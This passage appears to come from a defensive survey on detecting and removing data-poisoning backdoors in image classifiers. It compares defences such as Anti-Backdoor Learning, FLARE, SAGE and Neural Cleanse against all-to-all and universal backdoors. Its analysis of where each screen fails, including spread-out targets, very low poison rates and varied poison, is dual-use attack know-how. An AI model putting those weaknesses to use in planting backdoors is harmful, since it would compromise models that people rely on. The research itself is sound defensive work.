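*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tracked the training loss under nine attacks on CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the images poisoned. In six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data. The loss on clean images fell more slowly, because a network can learn to recognise a trigger such as a sticker long before it can tell a cat from a dog.

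Their defence turns this into a training procedure of 100 passes:

1. For the first 20 passes, the program lowers an image's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but pushes it back up whenever it falls below. Clean images stay near 0.5, but the loss on poisoned images drops so fast that many end up well below it.
2. The defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. For the other 80 passes, the program lowers the loss on the remaining 99% and raises it on the 1%, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and target.

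If 10% of the images are poisoned, at least 90% of them stay in the training set. Unlearning can still work because the poisoned images all have the same trigger and target, so what the network unlearns from 500 images applies to the rest of the poisoned images.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence lowered average attack success from 97.7% to 7.7%. It was weaker against triggers that blend into the whole image, where 16.2% remained. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) later tested the defence on a larger network at the same 10% poison rate, and 79.3% of the blended attack's success remained.

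This defence is poorly suited to the universal backdoor. Networks learn the backdoor's coded patch gradually and random patches only late in training, so neither would stand out at pass 20. On ImageNet-1K, the defence would set aside 1% of the images, or about 12,800. Even if these included all 2,000 poisoned images, more than four fifths of the images the network unlearned would be clean.

### Labels that survive a change to the image or the network

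A network that has learned that a yellow square means "speed limit" relies little on the rest of the image. *SCALE-UP* (2023) tests for this by multiplying the pixel values and checking whether the predicted label stays the same. Brightening a photograph of a stop sign soon washes out the lettering, and the prediction changes. If the sign has a trigger that stays visible after brightening, the prediction tends to stay at the target class.

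The method needs only a model's output labels, so a defender can use it on a model that somebody else runs. It works without clean images, although a few from each class can help set the threshold.

*IBD-PSC* (2024) changes the network instead of the image. It amplifies the weights in some batch-normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network on a similar scale, and an algorithm chooses how many layers to amplify. The network's confidence in its original prediction falls for clean images but stays steady for poisoned ones. Both methods were designed to check inputs to a finished model, but a defender can also run every training image through them.

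False alarms are a serious problem for SCALE-UP. Hou and colleagues found that it flagged 31.4% of the images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3% for IBD-PSC. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 4.6% and 0.05%. At those rates, SCALE-UP would flag about 59,000 clean images in a dataset the size of ImageNet-1K, and IBD-PSC would flag about 640.

### Several targets hide both signs

All-to-all attacks weaken both clues to poisoning, because the network has to recognise the traffic sign under the yellow square before it can give the attacker's answer. It therefore can't learn the poison much sooner than it learns to recognise the traffic signs, and changes that stop it from recognising a clean stop sign also stop it from recognising one with a square.

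Hou and colleagues confirmed the point about timing on CIFAR-10. During the first ten passes through the training data, the success rate of a single-target *BadNets* attack rose rapidly towards 100%, but the success rate of the all-to-all version stayed below the network's accuracy on clean images.

Wang and colleagues then measured how effective the attack remained against six defences. They used the same CIFAR-10 setup as in their attack tests, with a 5% poison rate, and averaged the results over five runs. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC only detect poison, so the team paired each with the unlearning stage from Anti-Backdoor Learning.

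| Targets | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | V&B | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 12.1% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 86.0% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 46.6% | 90.3% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 78.4% | 58.9% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 51.6% | 68.8% | 87.8% | 47.1% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 79.0% | 85.4% | 72.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 5.8% |

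V&B, short for "the Victim and the Beneficiary", also relies on early learning. Neural Cleanse searches a trained network for small patterns that push images towards one class, and fine-pruning removes parts of the network that ordinary images hardly activate.

Every defence worked well against attacks with one target except SCALE-UP, which left an attack success rate of 12.1%. Anti-Backdoor Learning and Neural Cleanse failed once there was a second target, while V&B and IBD-PSC failed more gradually as targets were added. Some results varied widely between runs. With five targets, IBD-PSC had a mean of 43.0% and a standard deviation of 35.6 points, so it probably stopped the attack in some runs and did little in others.

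Fine-pruning is the exception, since it left only 5.8% with ten targets. Hou and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10, 5.5% of an all-to-all attack, so this is probably not a fluke. But fine-pruning left 71.5% with five targets, and a defender doesn't know how many targets the attacker chose.

The failures also depend on the amount of poison. At a 0.2% rate, or 100 images, Anti-Backdoor Learning held attack success to at most 3.9% for every number of targets that Wang and colleagues tried, even when they had planned the assignment of classes to targets. With five planned targets, it cut success from 73.0% to 0.8%. With ten targets assigned in the usual cyclic order, success after the defence rose from 2.3% at a 0.2% rate to 10.3% at 0.4% and 44.1% at 0.6%. The defence may work better at the lowest rate because the 500 images it sets aside are five times as many as the poisoned ones,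 so they could include most of the poison.

The two groups got different results for Anti-Backdoor Learning at higher poisoning rates. Hou and colleagues report that it left about 12% of each of seven all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% rate, while the table above shows 79.0% left at 5%. This gap may be partly because the test that left 79.0% used a reduced learning rate for unlearning, as the standard rate had damaged accuracy on clean data. The 12% results may also contain an error, because for one trigger, WaNet, the clean accuracy and attack success after the defence are identical to two decimals in the single-target and all-to-all tests. It is therefore safer for an owner not to rely on the lower figure.

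A universal backdoor also has many targets, but the network doesn't have to recognise the source class, so the argument about perturbed labels doesn't apply. SCALE-UP's pixel scaling should leave a patch of pure black and white squares unchanged, since black stays at zero and white is already at the maximum. The universal backdoor might then show this sign more clearly than an all-to-all attack, but SCALE-UP's false alarms would still outnumber the 2,000 poisoned images.

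### Scrambling what the network knows

A defender can also make the poison stand out by deliberately damaging the network's ability to recognise clean images. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, call this Confusion Training. The defender first trains a network on the suspicious data, backdoor included. Training then continues on a mixture of suspicious images and images from a small clean set, with random wrong labels on the clean ones. At each step the program minimises

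[loss on suspicious images + (λ − 1) × loss on scrambled images] ÷ λ

where λ is greater than 2, so the scrambled images count for more. Their labels change at every step, which prevents the network from memorising them. After enough steps, the network can no longer match ordinary images to their labels. The scrambled images contain no triggers, however, so the link between trigger and target survives. The defender flags every training image whose label the network still predicts.

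The defender repeats this several times, dropping the images with the highest loss after each round, so that poison makes up a growing share of what is left. The clean set can be small, from 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, and doesn't need labels, because the backdoored network can supply them.

Qi and colleagues tried to keep the poison rate as low as possible for each attack. Confusion Training found at least 96% of the poison in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of clean images. Activation clustering found none of the poison in six of those attacks. Confusion Training found at least 94% of the poison in each of nine attacks on German traffic signs.

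Its success didn't extend to all-to-all attacks. Hou and colleagues found that it caught 0.4% to 15.5% of the poison in seven such attacks on CIFAR-10. This makes sense because these attacks depend on the network's ability to recognise the source class, which the scrambling destroys.

The effect on a universal backdoor is harder to predict. A random patch is linked directly to its class, so the link could survive the scrambling. A coded patch may work through the same features as ordinary images. If the network treats a white square as evidence of red, and the scrambling breaks the link between red and "stop", the trigger could fail along with ordinary classification.

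Confusion Training also has a class-by-class step. To reduce false alarms, it identifies the likely target classes with a method similar to SCAn's and flags images only in those classes. SCAn's comparison fails when most classes contain poison, so a defender worried about a universal backdoor should probably skip this step and accept more false alarms.

### Groups that don't help each other

If a defender trains one network on clean road signs and another on stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit", neither will do well on the other's images. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, use this mismatch to separate the two groups without knowing in advance which images are poisoned.

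They measure how well a set of images predicts itself. The defender trains a network on a random part of set *S*, often a quarter or a half, and measures the error on all of *S*. Call the average error ε(*S*). The defender then adds another set *T*, trains on a random part of the combined data, and measures the error on *S* again, which gives ε(*S* | *T*). The set *T* is incompatible with *S* if adding it doesn't help:

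ε(*S* | *T*) ≥ ε(*S*)

Jin and colleagues prove that if clean and poisoned data, and all their subsets, are incompatible in this sense, the smallest subset with the lowest error on itself is either all clean or all poisoned. There are too many subsets to search them all, so their algorithm approximates the search. It trains on a sample, keeps the images with the lowest loss, and repeats this with a smaller set each time. The defender removes the final set from the data and runs the algorithm again on the rest, until every image is in a group.

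The defender trains one network on each group and has the networks vote on which of the other groups are clean. A network votes for a group if it correctly classifies more than half of that group's examples, and its vote is weighted by the size of the group it was trained on. The defender keeps a group in the training set if the votes for it represent more than half of the data.

The defence reduced attack success below 1% in 134 of 165 tests. The tests included 12 all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, of which the defence stopped eight. It stopped all four attacks that poisoned 5% of each class, but only two of four at 10% and two of four at 20%. These all-to-all results are better than those of most defences in the table above, but Jin and colleagues used a stricter threshold and a different measure of success, which counts only images that the network classifies correctly without the trigger.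 Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 93% to 91%.

Even the 5% tests had 250 poisoned images in each class, far more than the two per class in a universal backdoor. Coded triggers may also violate the assumption behind the proof. If the network learns from clean photographs that a red, round sign with lettering is a stop sign, those photographs help it classify an image whose trigger codes for those features, so the clean data would be compatible with the poison. In the digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues, extra clean images made a trigger work on more digits, which shows that clean data can help a backdoor in practice.

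### FLARE

Hou and colleagues designed FLARE for attacks that don't show the signs of a simple backdoor. They found that poisoned images could stand out in early, middle or late layers, depending on the attack, so FLARE combines evidence from all of them. It needs no clean images and works as follows:

1. **Train** a network on the suspicious data in the ordinary way.
2. **Align the layers.** Each filter in a layer produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. The batch-normalisation layer stores the usual average and spread for that map, and FLARE uses them to convert each number into a score between 0 and 1. Typical values score high, while unusually large or small ones score low.
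3. **Keep the most abnormal value** in each feature map, which is the one with the lowest score. Together, these values give every image one long list of numbers that covers all layers.
4. **Drop late layers.** The last layers separate cats from trucks, so clean images split into many groups there. FLARE removes one layer at a time from the end until most images form a single stable group.
5. **Cluster the whole dataset.** FLARE compresses the lists and splits the images into two clusters by density.
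6. **Flag the more stable cluster.** FLARE raises the density needed to stay in a cluster and records how long each cluster lasts before it breaks up. Images with the same trigger should be packed tightly and stay together longer.

The defender can then delete the flagged images and retrain, or use them to unlearn the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the extraction and clustering added three minutes to a training run of about 23 minutes.

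Hou and colleagues tested all-to-one, all-to-all and untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack gives each poisoned image a random label, so the trigger makes the model err without favouring any class. All results in the next two tables use a ResNet-18 and a 10% poison rate.

| Attack type | Poison found, CIFAR-10 | Clean images flagged, CIFAR-10 | Poison found, Tiny ImageNet | Clean images flagged, Tiny ImageNet |
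|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 98.1–100% | Up to 0.02% | 93.7–100% | Below 0.1% |
| All-to-all | 95.8–100% | Up to 0.27% | 99.6–100% | Below 0.1% |
| Untargeted | 80.5–100% | Up to 0.10% | 100% | Below 0.1% |
| No poison | | 0.01% | | 2.89% |

The ranges cover 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 10 on Tiny ImageNet. The other screens did far worse when an attack had more than one target. The next table shows the share of poison each screen found on CIFAR-10.

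| Screen | All-to-one | All-to-all | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0–99.9% | 0–0.04% | 0–0.7% |
| SCALE-UP | 26.3–100% | 4.3–33.1% | 6.0–16.5% |
| IBD-PSC | 99.98–100% | 7.6–35.0% | 3.0–9.0% |
| Confusion Training | 0–100% | 0.4–15.5% | 0.1–10.5% |
| FLARE | 98.1–100% | 95.8–100% | 80.5–100% |

A few pairs of results for different attacks are identical to two decimal places, which suggests copying errors, but the differences between FLARE and the other screens are too large for such errors to matter much.

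FLARE's perfect score on the clean-label attack deserves more caution. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, the size of one class, so the attacker probably poisoned the entire target class. After FLARE removed the flagged images, the retrained network's clean accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 94.2% for a clean network. Losing one of the ten classes from the training set would cause a drop of about that size. Finding a whole class of altered images is easier than finding a few among clean ones, and in later tests FLARE discarded too much clean data under clean-label attacks.

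The method also depends on a threshold for when the main group counts as stable. Settings from 0.01 to 0.03 worked for all five attacks Hou and colleagues tried. At 0.05, FLARE flagged 40.7% of clean images in an all-to-all attack and 33.9% in a clean-label one. A defender would probably notice losing that many clean images, but might not know which setting to use instead.

FLARE always flags one of its two clusters, so it will remove some images even from a dataset that contains no poison. At the Tiny ImageNet rate of 2.89%, it would remove about 37,000 images from a dataset the size of ImageNet-1K.

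### Would a universal backdoor form one cluster?

FLARE's all-to-all tests used many labels but not a separate trigger for each class. They also used a lot of poison, about 500 images per class on CIFAR-10. When Hou and colleagues lowered the total poisoning rate to 2% for five attacks, FLARE still found nearly all of the poison, but 2% is 1,000 images in a dataset of 50,000. A universal backdoor with two samples per class poisons 0.16% of the dataset, less than a twelfth of the lowest rate they tested.

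A cluster might still form, because the coded patches all put a grid of sharp edges in the same corner, even though their patterns of black and white differ. Early layers respond to edges, and FLARE keeps those layers. FLARE also found between 95.8% and 99.98% of the poison in the all-to-all versions of three attacks whose triggers vary from image to image. Poisoned images can evidently cluster without identical triggers, as long as the triggers disturb the network in a similar way.

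The low poison rate is a bigger obstacle. FLARE splits the images only once, into two clusters, so the 2,000 poisoned images have to stand out against every natural group among 1.28 million. A few thousand product photographs on a plain white background could form a tighter cluster than the poison. The blended triggers and the faint noise in *IU* would also leave weaker traces in early layers than a patch does. An owner training a vision transformer would need to run FLARE on a separate network, since most transformers lack the batch-normalisation layers it uses.

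If the cluster did form, FLARE would be well suited to universal backdoors, the attack that class-by-class screens handle worst. FLARE ignores labels when it clusters, so thousands of poisoned samples in other classes would help expose a single one in a critical class. None of the 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 or the ten on Tiny ImageNet tested this, so FLARE is worth trying on a universal backdoor, but there is not yet enough evidence to rely on it.

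### Triggers and natural features

Screens like FLARE rely on poison differing in some general way from ordinary data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a defender cannot tell the two apart without assuming something about the data or the attack.

Their main example is a trigger that looks natural. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels correct. A network trained on these images became more likely to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to another picture. A normal dataset could also contain photographs of cats in hats, so it isn't obvious why a screen should remove the poisoned ones.

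By most definitions, a classifier can also have a backdoor without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", because it learned to rely on the ball from the training photographs in that class. Deleting the images that caused this would mean deleting the class.

Every screen must rely on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poison has separate features, and attackers have designed triggers that avoid this separation. Incompatibility clustering assumes that poison doesn't help the network classify clean images, but a clean-label attack can break that assumption because its labels are correct.

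Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be a network's average score for the labels of images with a certain feature, after training on exactly *k* other images with that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from one more image:

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

A successful backdoor must be strong at some point, because the score rises from low with no poison to high with all of it. If a natural feature were even stronger, an attacker could use that feature as the trigger instead, so a defender would have as much reason to worry about it as about the backdoor.

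The researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset to estimate how much each training image helped a network classify every other image. They then searched for a group of images that helped each other unusually strongly. They removed the 10% of images with the highest scores in seven of eight tests, and 20% in the other.

After retraining, the networks classified triggered images almost as accurately as clean ones in all eight tests. In one test with 1.5% poison, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, compared with 31.0% after the spectral screen and 20.2% after SPECTRE. Incompatibility clustering reached 86.2% in that test and did about as well in most of the others, with far less computation. Its worst result was 71.3%, in a clean-label attack.

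In a test with 5% poison, the strength-based screen failed at first because it used random subsets with half of the data, and half of the poison was enough for the network to learn the trigger fully. Adding another poisoned image changed nothing, so the trigger appeared to have no strength. Reducing the subsets to 30% of the data solved the problem. Lin and colleagues describe a similar saturation in *IU*.

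This approach is unusually well suited to detecting a universal backdoor, because cross-class transfer is a form of the help between images that Khaddaj and colleagues measure. The attack's main strength could therefore reveal the poison, even with only two poisoned samples per class. However, they tested only single-target attacks, and the method would require enormous computing resources. A complete record of how each training image affects every other has 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10 and about 1.6 trillion for ImageNet-1K, and estimating them requires training thousands of networks.

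The argument by Khaddaj and colleagues is most convincing for poison with correct labels. If a screen flags 2,000 photographs with the same grid in one corner, the dataset's owner can't tell from their features alone whether the grid is a trigger or a photo agency's logo. But if the photographs include a stop sign labelled "parking" and a dog labelled "truck", those labels are wrong whatever the grid is. A person can spot these errors by looking at the pictures, without a theory of how triggers behave, so the owner should inspect a sample before deleting the whole group.

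## Cleaning with a small hand-checked sample

People are much better at noticing wrong labels than altered pictures. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. The inspectors saw every image with its label and marked it as clean or suspicious. The sets covered 16 attacks.

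| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poison that inspectors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 1 | 8.3% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Only the image | 5 | Over 86% |

Marking 100 images at random would miss about 90% of the poison, so the professionals did little better than chance on correctly labelled images. They also flagged 9.1% of the clean images.

Poisoned images may not be much easier to spot by eye in larger pictures than in CIFAR-10's tiny ones. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told 20 people what triggers typically look like, then asked them to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. The participants picked the wrong image 80.4% of the time on ImageNet pictures and 79.5% on pictures of cars, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing. The attack hides its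 trigger in pictures made by an image generator, so poisoned images might be easier to spot among ordinary photographs.

The universal backdoor changes labels, so it is better suited to inspection, but a checker who misses one poisoned image in ten still misses too many. In the earlier example of 50 poisoned samples in ten critical classes, a checker who recognises 99% of them has a 61% chance of finding all 50. At the measured rate of 89.2%, the chance is about 0.3% (0.892^50). Wrong labels are probably easier to see on full-size photographs, so the real chance should be higher.

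### Poison in the reference set

Inspecting a small sample can still help, because many defences need only a few hundred clean images to compare the rest with. Zeng and colleagues tested how well five such defences work when some of these reference images are bad.

| Defence | Bad reference images | Measure | Clean references | With bad references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poison found | 99.95% | 3.1% |
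| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success left | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Ranking of backdoored above clean models (50% is chance) | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success left | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy after training on mislabelled data | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Three of the five defences broke down when 1% or less of the reference set was contaminated. The figures for Neural Cleanse and MW-Net come from much heavier contamination, and even then MW-Net did better than training without a defence, which gave 70.0%.

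Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift picks a reference set automatically. It tries to split the data so that a network trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Poisoned images should end up in the second part, since a network trained on clean images predicts their labels poorly. The defender then takes the same number of top-ranked images from each class. In 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images it picked contained no poison. On German traffic signs, I-BAU left a *BadNets* attack with 10.7% of its success when given references from Meta-Sift, and 96.6% when given randomly chosen ones.

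Meta-Sift assumes that poison is a minority in every class, which is true of a universal backdoor. But in the main tests, Zeng and colleagues poisoned at least a tenth of the target class or a fifth of the dataset, and they used only ten ImageNet classes at a time. Across attacks and datasets, the method could reliably pick out about 5% of the data as clean, which is plenty for a reference set but too little to train a good classifier.

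### How SAGE scores an image

An inspection that is careful enough to confirm clean images will sometimes confirm poisoned ones too. SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues published in 2026, uses both:

1. The defender trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so that images with the same label get similar features. In each step, the network sees 200 images with known labels and has to predict the labels of 600 others from their similarity to those 200.
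2. The defender stops training and uses the network to compute 256 features for every image in the suspicious dataset.
3. The defender compares each image with a small verified set of clean and poisoned images, and gives it a score between 0 and 1.
4. The defender removes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

The score for an image *x* is

score(*x*) = Σ *g*(*j*) · e^(τ · sim(*x*, *j*)) ÷ Σ e^(τ · sim(*x*, *j*))

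Both sums run over the verified images *j*. If image *j* is poisoned, *g*(*j*) is 1, and if it is clean, *g*(*j*) is 0. The function sim is the cosine similarity of the features, which ranges from −1 to 1. The network learns the scale τ during training, and a larger τ gives more weight to the closest matches.

Suppose the verified set has three images and τ is 13, one of the values used in the paper. The similarities below are invented, and the weights are divided by the largest weight to make them easier to read.

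| Verified image | *g* | Similarity to *x* | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned speed-limit sign | 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Clean speed-limit sign | 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Clean parking sign | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The score is 1.00 ÷ (1.00 + 0.27 + 0.01) = 0.78, so the defender removes the image. The parking sign hardly affects the score. The paper also reports a τ of 3.5 from another training run, which would lower the score to 0.51.

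The scoring step doesn't train on the verified images, so a small set can't cause overfitting. The default for CIFAR-10 is 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two known poisons.

### What SAGE found and what it missed

Han and colleagues first tested three clean-label attacks that have no trigger. These attacks alter training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. When CIFAR-10 contained 500 poisoned images, SAGE found an average of at least 480 in every setting and removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set. The attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials.

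Stopping these attacks doesn't always require such high recall. Deep k-NN, which checks whether an image's label matches those of its nearest neighbours, found at most 219 of the 500 on average and still held attack success to 20% or less. It also needs no verified images.

On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, and 61 of the 187 images it removed were clean. Attack success fell from 30% to 10%, but this drop from six successes to two in 20 trials could be chance. Han and colleagues tried only one attack on this dataset.

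The four backdoor tests on CIFAR-10 are more relevant to a defender worried about triggers. Each attack poisoned 500 images, a tenth of the target class. Each cell lists attack success, followed by clean accuracy.

| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% / 95.2% | 89.7% / 94.7% | 93.8% / 94.7% | 93.7% / 94.5% |
| SAGE | 13.1% / 92.8% | 27.2% / 94.9% | 46.2% / 94.7% | 34.0% / 94.0% |
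| Activation clustering | 4.3% / 90.2% | 89.2% / 94.7% | 93.8% / 94.5% | 93.8% / 94.1% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4% / 90.5% | 89.6% / 94.3% | 56.1% / 94.3% | 76.1% / 94.0% |
| Confusion Training | 9.9% / 91.5% | 80.7% / 94.8% | 56.8% / 94.1% | 76.1% / 94.5% |
| FLARE | 4.5% / 53.6% | 7.0% / 55.1% | 10.2% / 45.9% | 7.2% / 49.4% |

SAGE offers the best compromise on the three "Wicked" attacks, but it does not stop them reliably, since they still succeed between a quarter and almost half of the time. On Narcissus, three other methods stopped more of the attack than SAGE did, but their clean accuracy was one to three points lower.

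FLARE's low attack success is little evidence that it works, because the retrained classifiers got about half of ordinary images wrong. Hou and colleagues did not see this loss of accuracy in their main tests, but they used a 10% poison rate, compared with 1% here. With less poison, FLARE may have removed a large natural group of images instead of the poisoned ones.

The "Wicked" attacks come from *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The attacker supplies the images for a single class and poisons the ones that least resemble the rest of the class. SAGE may have done worse here than on Narcissus because these unusual images also differ from each other, so two known examples represent the rest poorly. Han and colleagues say more varied poison is a likely way to attack SAGE, but they haven't tested an attacker who deliberately varies the poison.

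### Why every class needs a clean reference

SAGE's mistakes depended heavily on which classes the clean references came from. When Han and colleagues took equal numbers from each class, the method wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images. When they picked the references at random, it removed about 1,500 to 2,200. With random references, SAGE also needed about five known poisons instead of two to reach similar recall.

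The formula explains this. If the verified set contains no clean truck, an ordinary truck has no close match among the clean images, and the most similar image may be a poisoned image of a car. On average, a random sample of 20 CIFAR-10 images misses about 1.2 of the ten classes (10 × 0.9^20). Each missing class puts up to 5,000 clean images at risk.

The figure of 180 to 220 may be optimistic, because SAGE removed about 270 to 505 clean images in the paper's main results, which also use balanced references. Even the higher figure is far below the number lost with random references, so the advice to cover every class holds. This includes low-priority classes, because a defender who verified clean images only from the critical classes would lose many good images from the others.

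### Finding the first poisons

The default of 22 images doesn't include the images a defender must check to find two known poisons. At a 1% poison rate, a defender with perfect judgement would have to check about 200 random images to find two. Inspectors who recognise only 14% of clean-label poison would need to check about 1,400. If they also made false alarms at the same rate as in the study by Zeng and colleagues, they would flag about 130 clean images, so two images picked from those they flagged would probably both be clean. Han and colleagues therefore assume that a forensic expert examines the images slowly.

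Known poisons can also come from a past attack. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes methods that start from a misclassified input and trace the training samples responsible. Two of these methods worked less well when the training data was unbalanced.

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) describes BaDLoss, which a defender could use without any known examples of poison. BaDLoss records how the loss on each image changes over 30 passes through the data and compares that curve with the curves of 250 verified clean images. The defender then removes the 40% of images whose curves differ most. This catches poison that a network learns either unusually slowly or unusually fast.

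Alex and colleagues put seven attacks with different target classes into CIFAR-10 at once. BaDLoss left an average attack success of 8.0%, while six other defences averaged 64.5%. But BaDLoss removes 40% of the training images, which would be about 510,000 in a dataset the size of ImageNet-1K, and the removals may affect small classes most.

The same experiments give another example of poison in one class helping an attack on another. On traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger worked 1% of the time by itself but over 90% of the time when the data also contained the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suspect that the attack that put a patch in the same corner was responsible, even though it had a different target class. The patch may have made the network more sensitive to that corner.

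### Two checked images per class, with 1,000 classes

For a dataset like ImageNet-1K, two images per class means checking 2,000 images, or 0.16% of the data. At one minute each, that would take about 33 hours. The table applies this check to the three cases in the earlier plan. We assume that images are chosen at random within each class and that the inspector recognises all poison.

| Case in the plan | Poisoned images among the 2,000, on average | Chance of finding none |
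|---|---|---|
| 128 in one critical class | 0.2 | 83% |
| Two in every class | 3.1 | 4% |
| One in each critical class and 4,500 in the others | 7.0 | 0.1% |

Checking a few images from every class is therefore a good way to detect poison that is spread across classes. It would usually miss a concentrated attack, so the defender should check more images from the critical classes. Checking 50 from each of ten critical classes and two from each of the others takes 2,480 images. If one critical class contained 128 poisoned images with wrong labels, inspectors who recognise 89% of such images would find none of them only 1.5% of the time. If the poisoned images had correct labels and inspectors recognised 14% of them, they would find none about half of the time.

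Using the 2,000 images as references for SAGE raises a new problem, because two known poisons would have to outweigh 2,000 clean images instead of the 20 in the CIFAR-10 default. If an image were equally similar to all the clean references, it would have to be closer to the known poisons by ln(10) ÷ 13, or 0.18, with 20 clean references, and by ln(1,000) ÷ 13, or 0.53, with 2,000. The real gap would be smaller, because most clean references come from unrelated classes and count for less. But a defender would probably need more known poisons or a lower threshold for removal. The same effect may have contributed to the low recall on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

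Mistakes in the verified set would also matter. With two known poisons, wrongly verifying two similar poisons as clean would lower the score of other poisoned images to 0.5 or below. Han and colleagues did not test this.

They also did not test poison spread over several classes, and the method seems poorly suited to a universal backdoor. SAGE ignores the label of the image it scores, and its network learns to group images by what they show. A photo of a dog with a patch in the corner, labeled "truck", would therefore probably match the clean dog photos and stay in the training set.

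## Checking and repairing the trained model

An owner who downloaded a finished model, or deleted the images after training, cannot screen the data. They can still look for a backdoor in the network itself and try to train it away. Both tasks are much harder when the attacker targeted every class instead of only one.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

To make an ordinary network classify every road sign as "parking", someone would have to cover much of each sign. If the network has a backdoor for "parking", a small square is enough. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this difference into a test. For each class *y*, a program searches for a mask *m*, which sets how much of each pixel to cover, and a pattern to put there. It tries to minimise

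loss(*y*) + λ × size(*m*)

The loss is low when the network assigns the altered images to *y*. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that the pattern works on more than 99% of a set of clean images while covering as little as possible. The defender then compares the sizes of the patterns for all classes:

anomaly index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

A class with an unusually small pattern and an index above 2 probably has a backdoor. The sizes below, in pixels, are invented.

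| Class | Backdoor in one class | Backdoor in every class |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 62 | 16 |
| Give way | 70 | 15 |
| Speed limit | 16 | 17 |
| No entry | 58 | 16 |
| Parking | 66 | 18 |

In the first model, "speed limit" has an index of 7.8. In the second, no class has an index above 2, although all five have a backdoor. The method only compares classes with each other, so it can't detect backdoors when all classes are equally affected.

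Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks with 10 to 2,622 classes. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions stayed below 2. But on German traffic signs, detection became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoor.

Even when the outlier test failed, the search still recovered the right trigger for every infected class. The defender can repair the network by adding these triggers to clean images, keeping the correct labels, and training it a little further on those images. When all 43 traffic-sign classes had backdoors, doing this for every class cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

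The full search on a large face network with 2,622 classes took up to 17 days on one graphics card of the time, which suggests about six and a half days for a network with 1,000 classes. The search also favours small patterns, so it may not recover triggers that cover the whole image, like those in *IU*.

### Repair with trusted images

Three other methods need only a small set of trusted images:

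- **Fine-tuning** trains the network further on these images, while a setting called weight decay shrinks weights that the images don't need.
- **Fine-pruning** removes filters that clean images hardly activate, since the trigger may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the network to recover lost accuracy.
- **Neural attention distillation** fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original until its inner layers respond to images in the same way as the copy's.

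Schneider and colleagues tried these methods and Neural Cleanse on their universal backdoor, using the patch trigger on ImageNet-1K. Methods that needed clean data used 1% of the dataset, about 12,800 images. They stopped any repair that lowered clean accuracy by more than two percentage points. The table shows how many percentage points each method cut from the attack's success rate.

| Method | Coded patch, 2,000 poisoned samples | Coded patch, 5,000 | Coded patch, 8,000 | Random patch, 8,000 |
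|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success before repair | 80.1% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 6.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Attention distillation | 6.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

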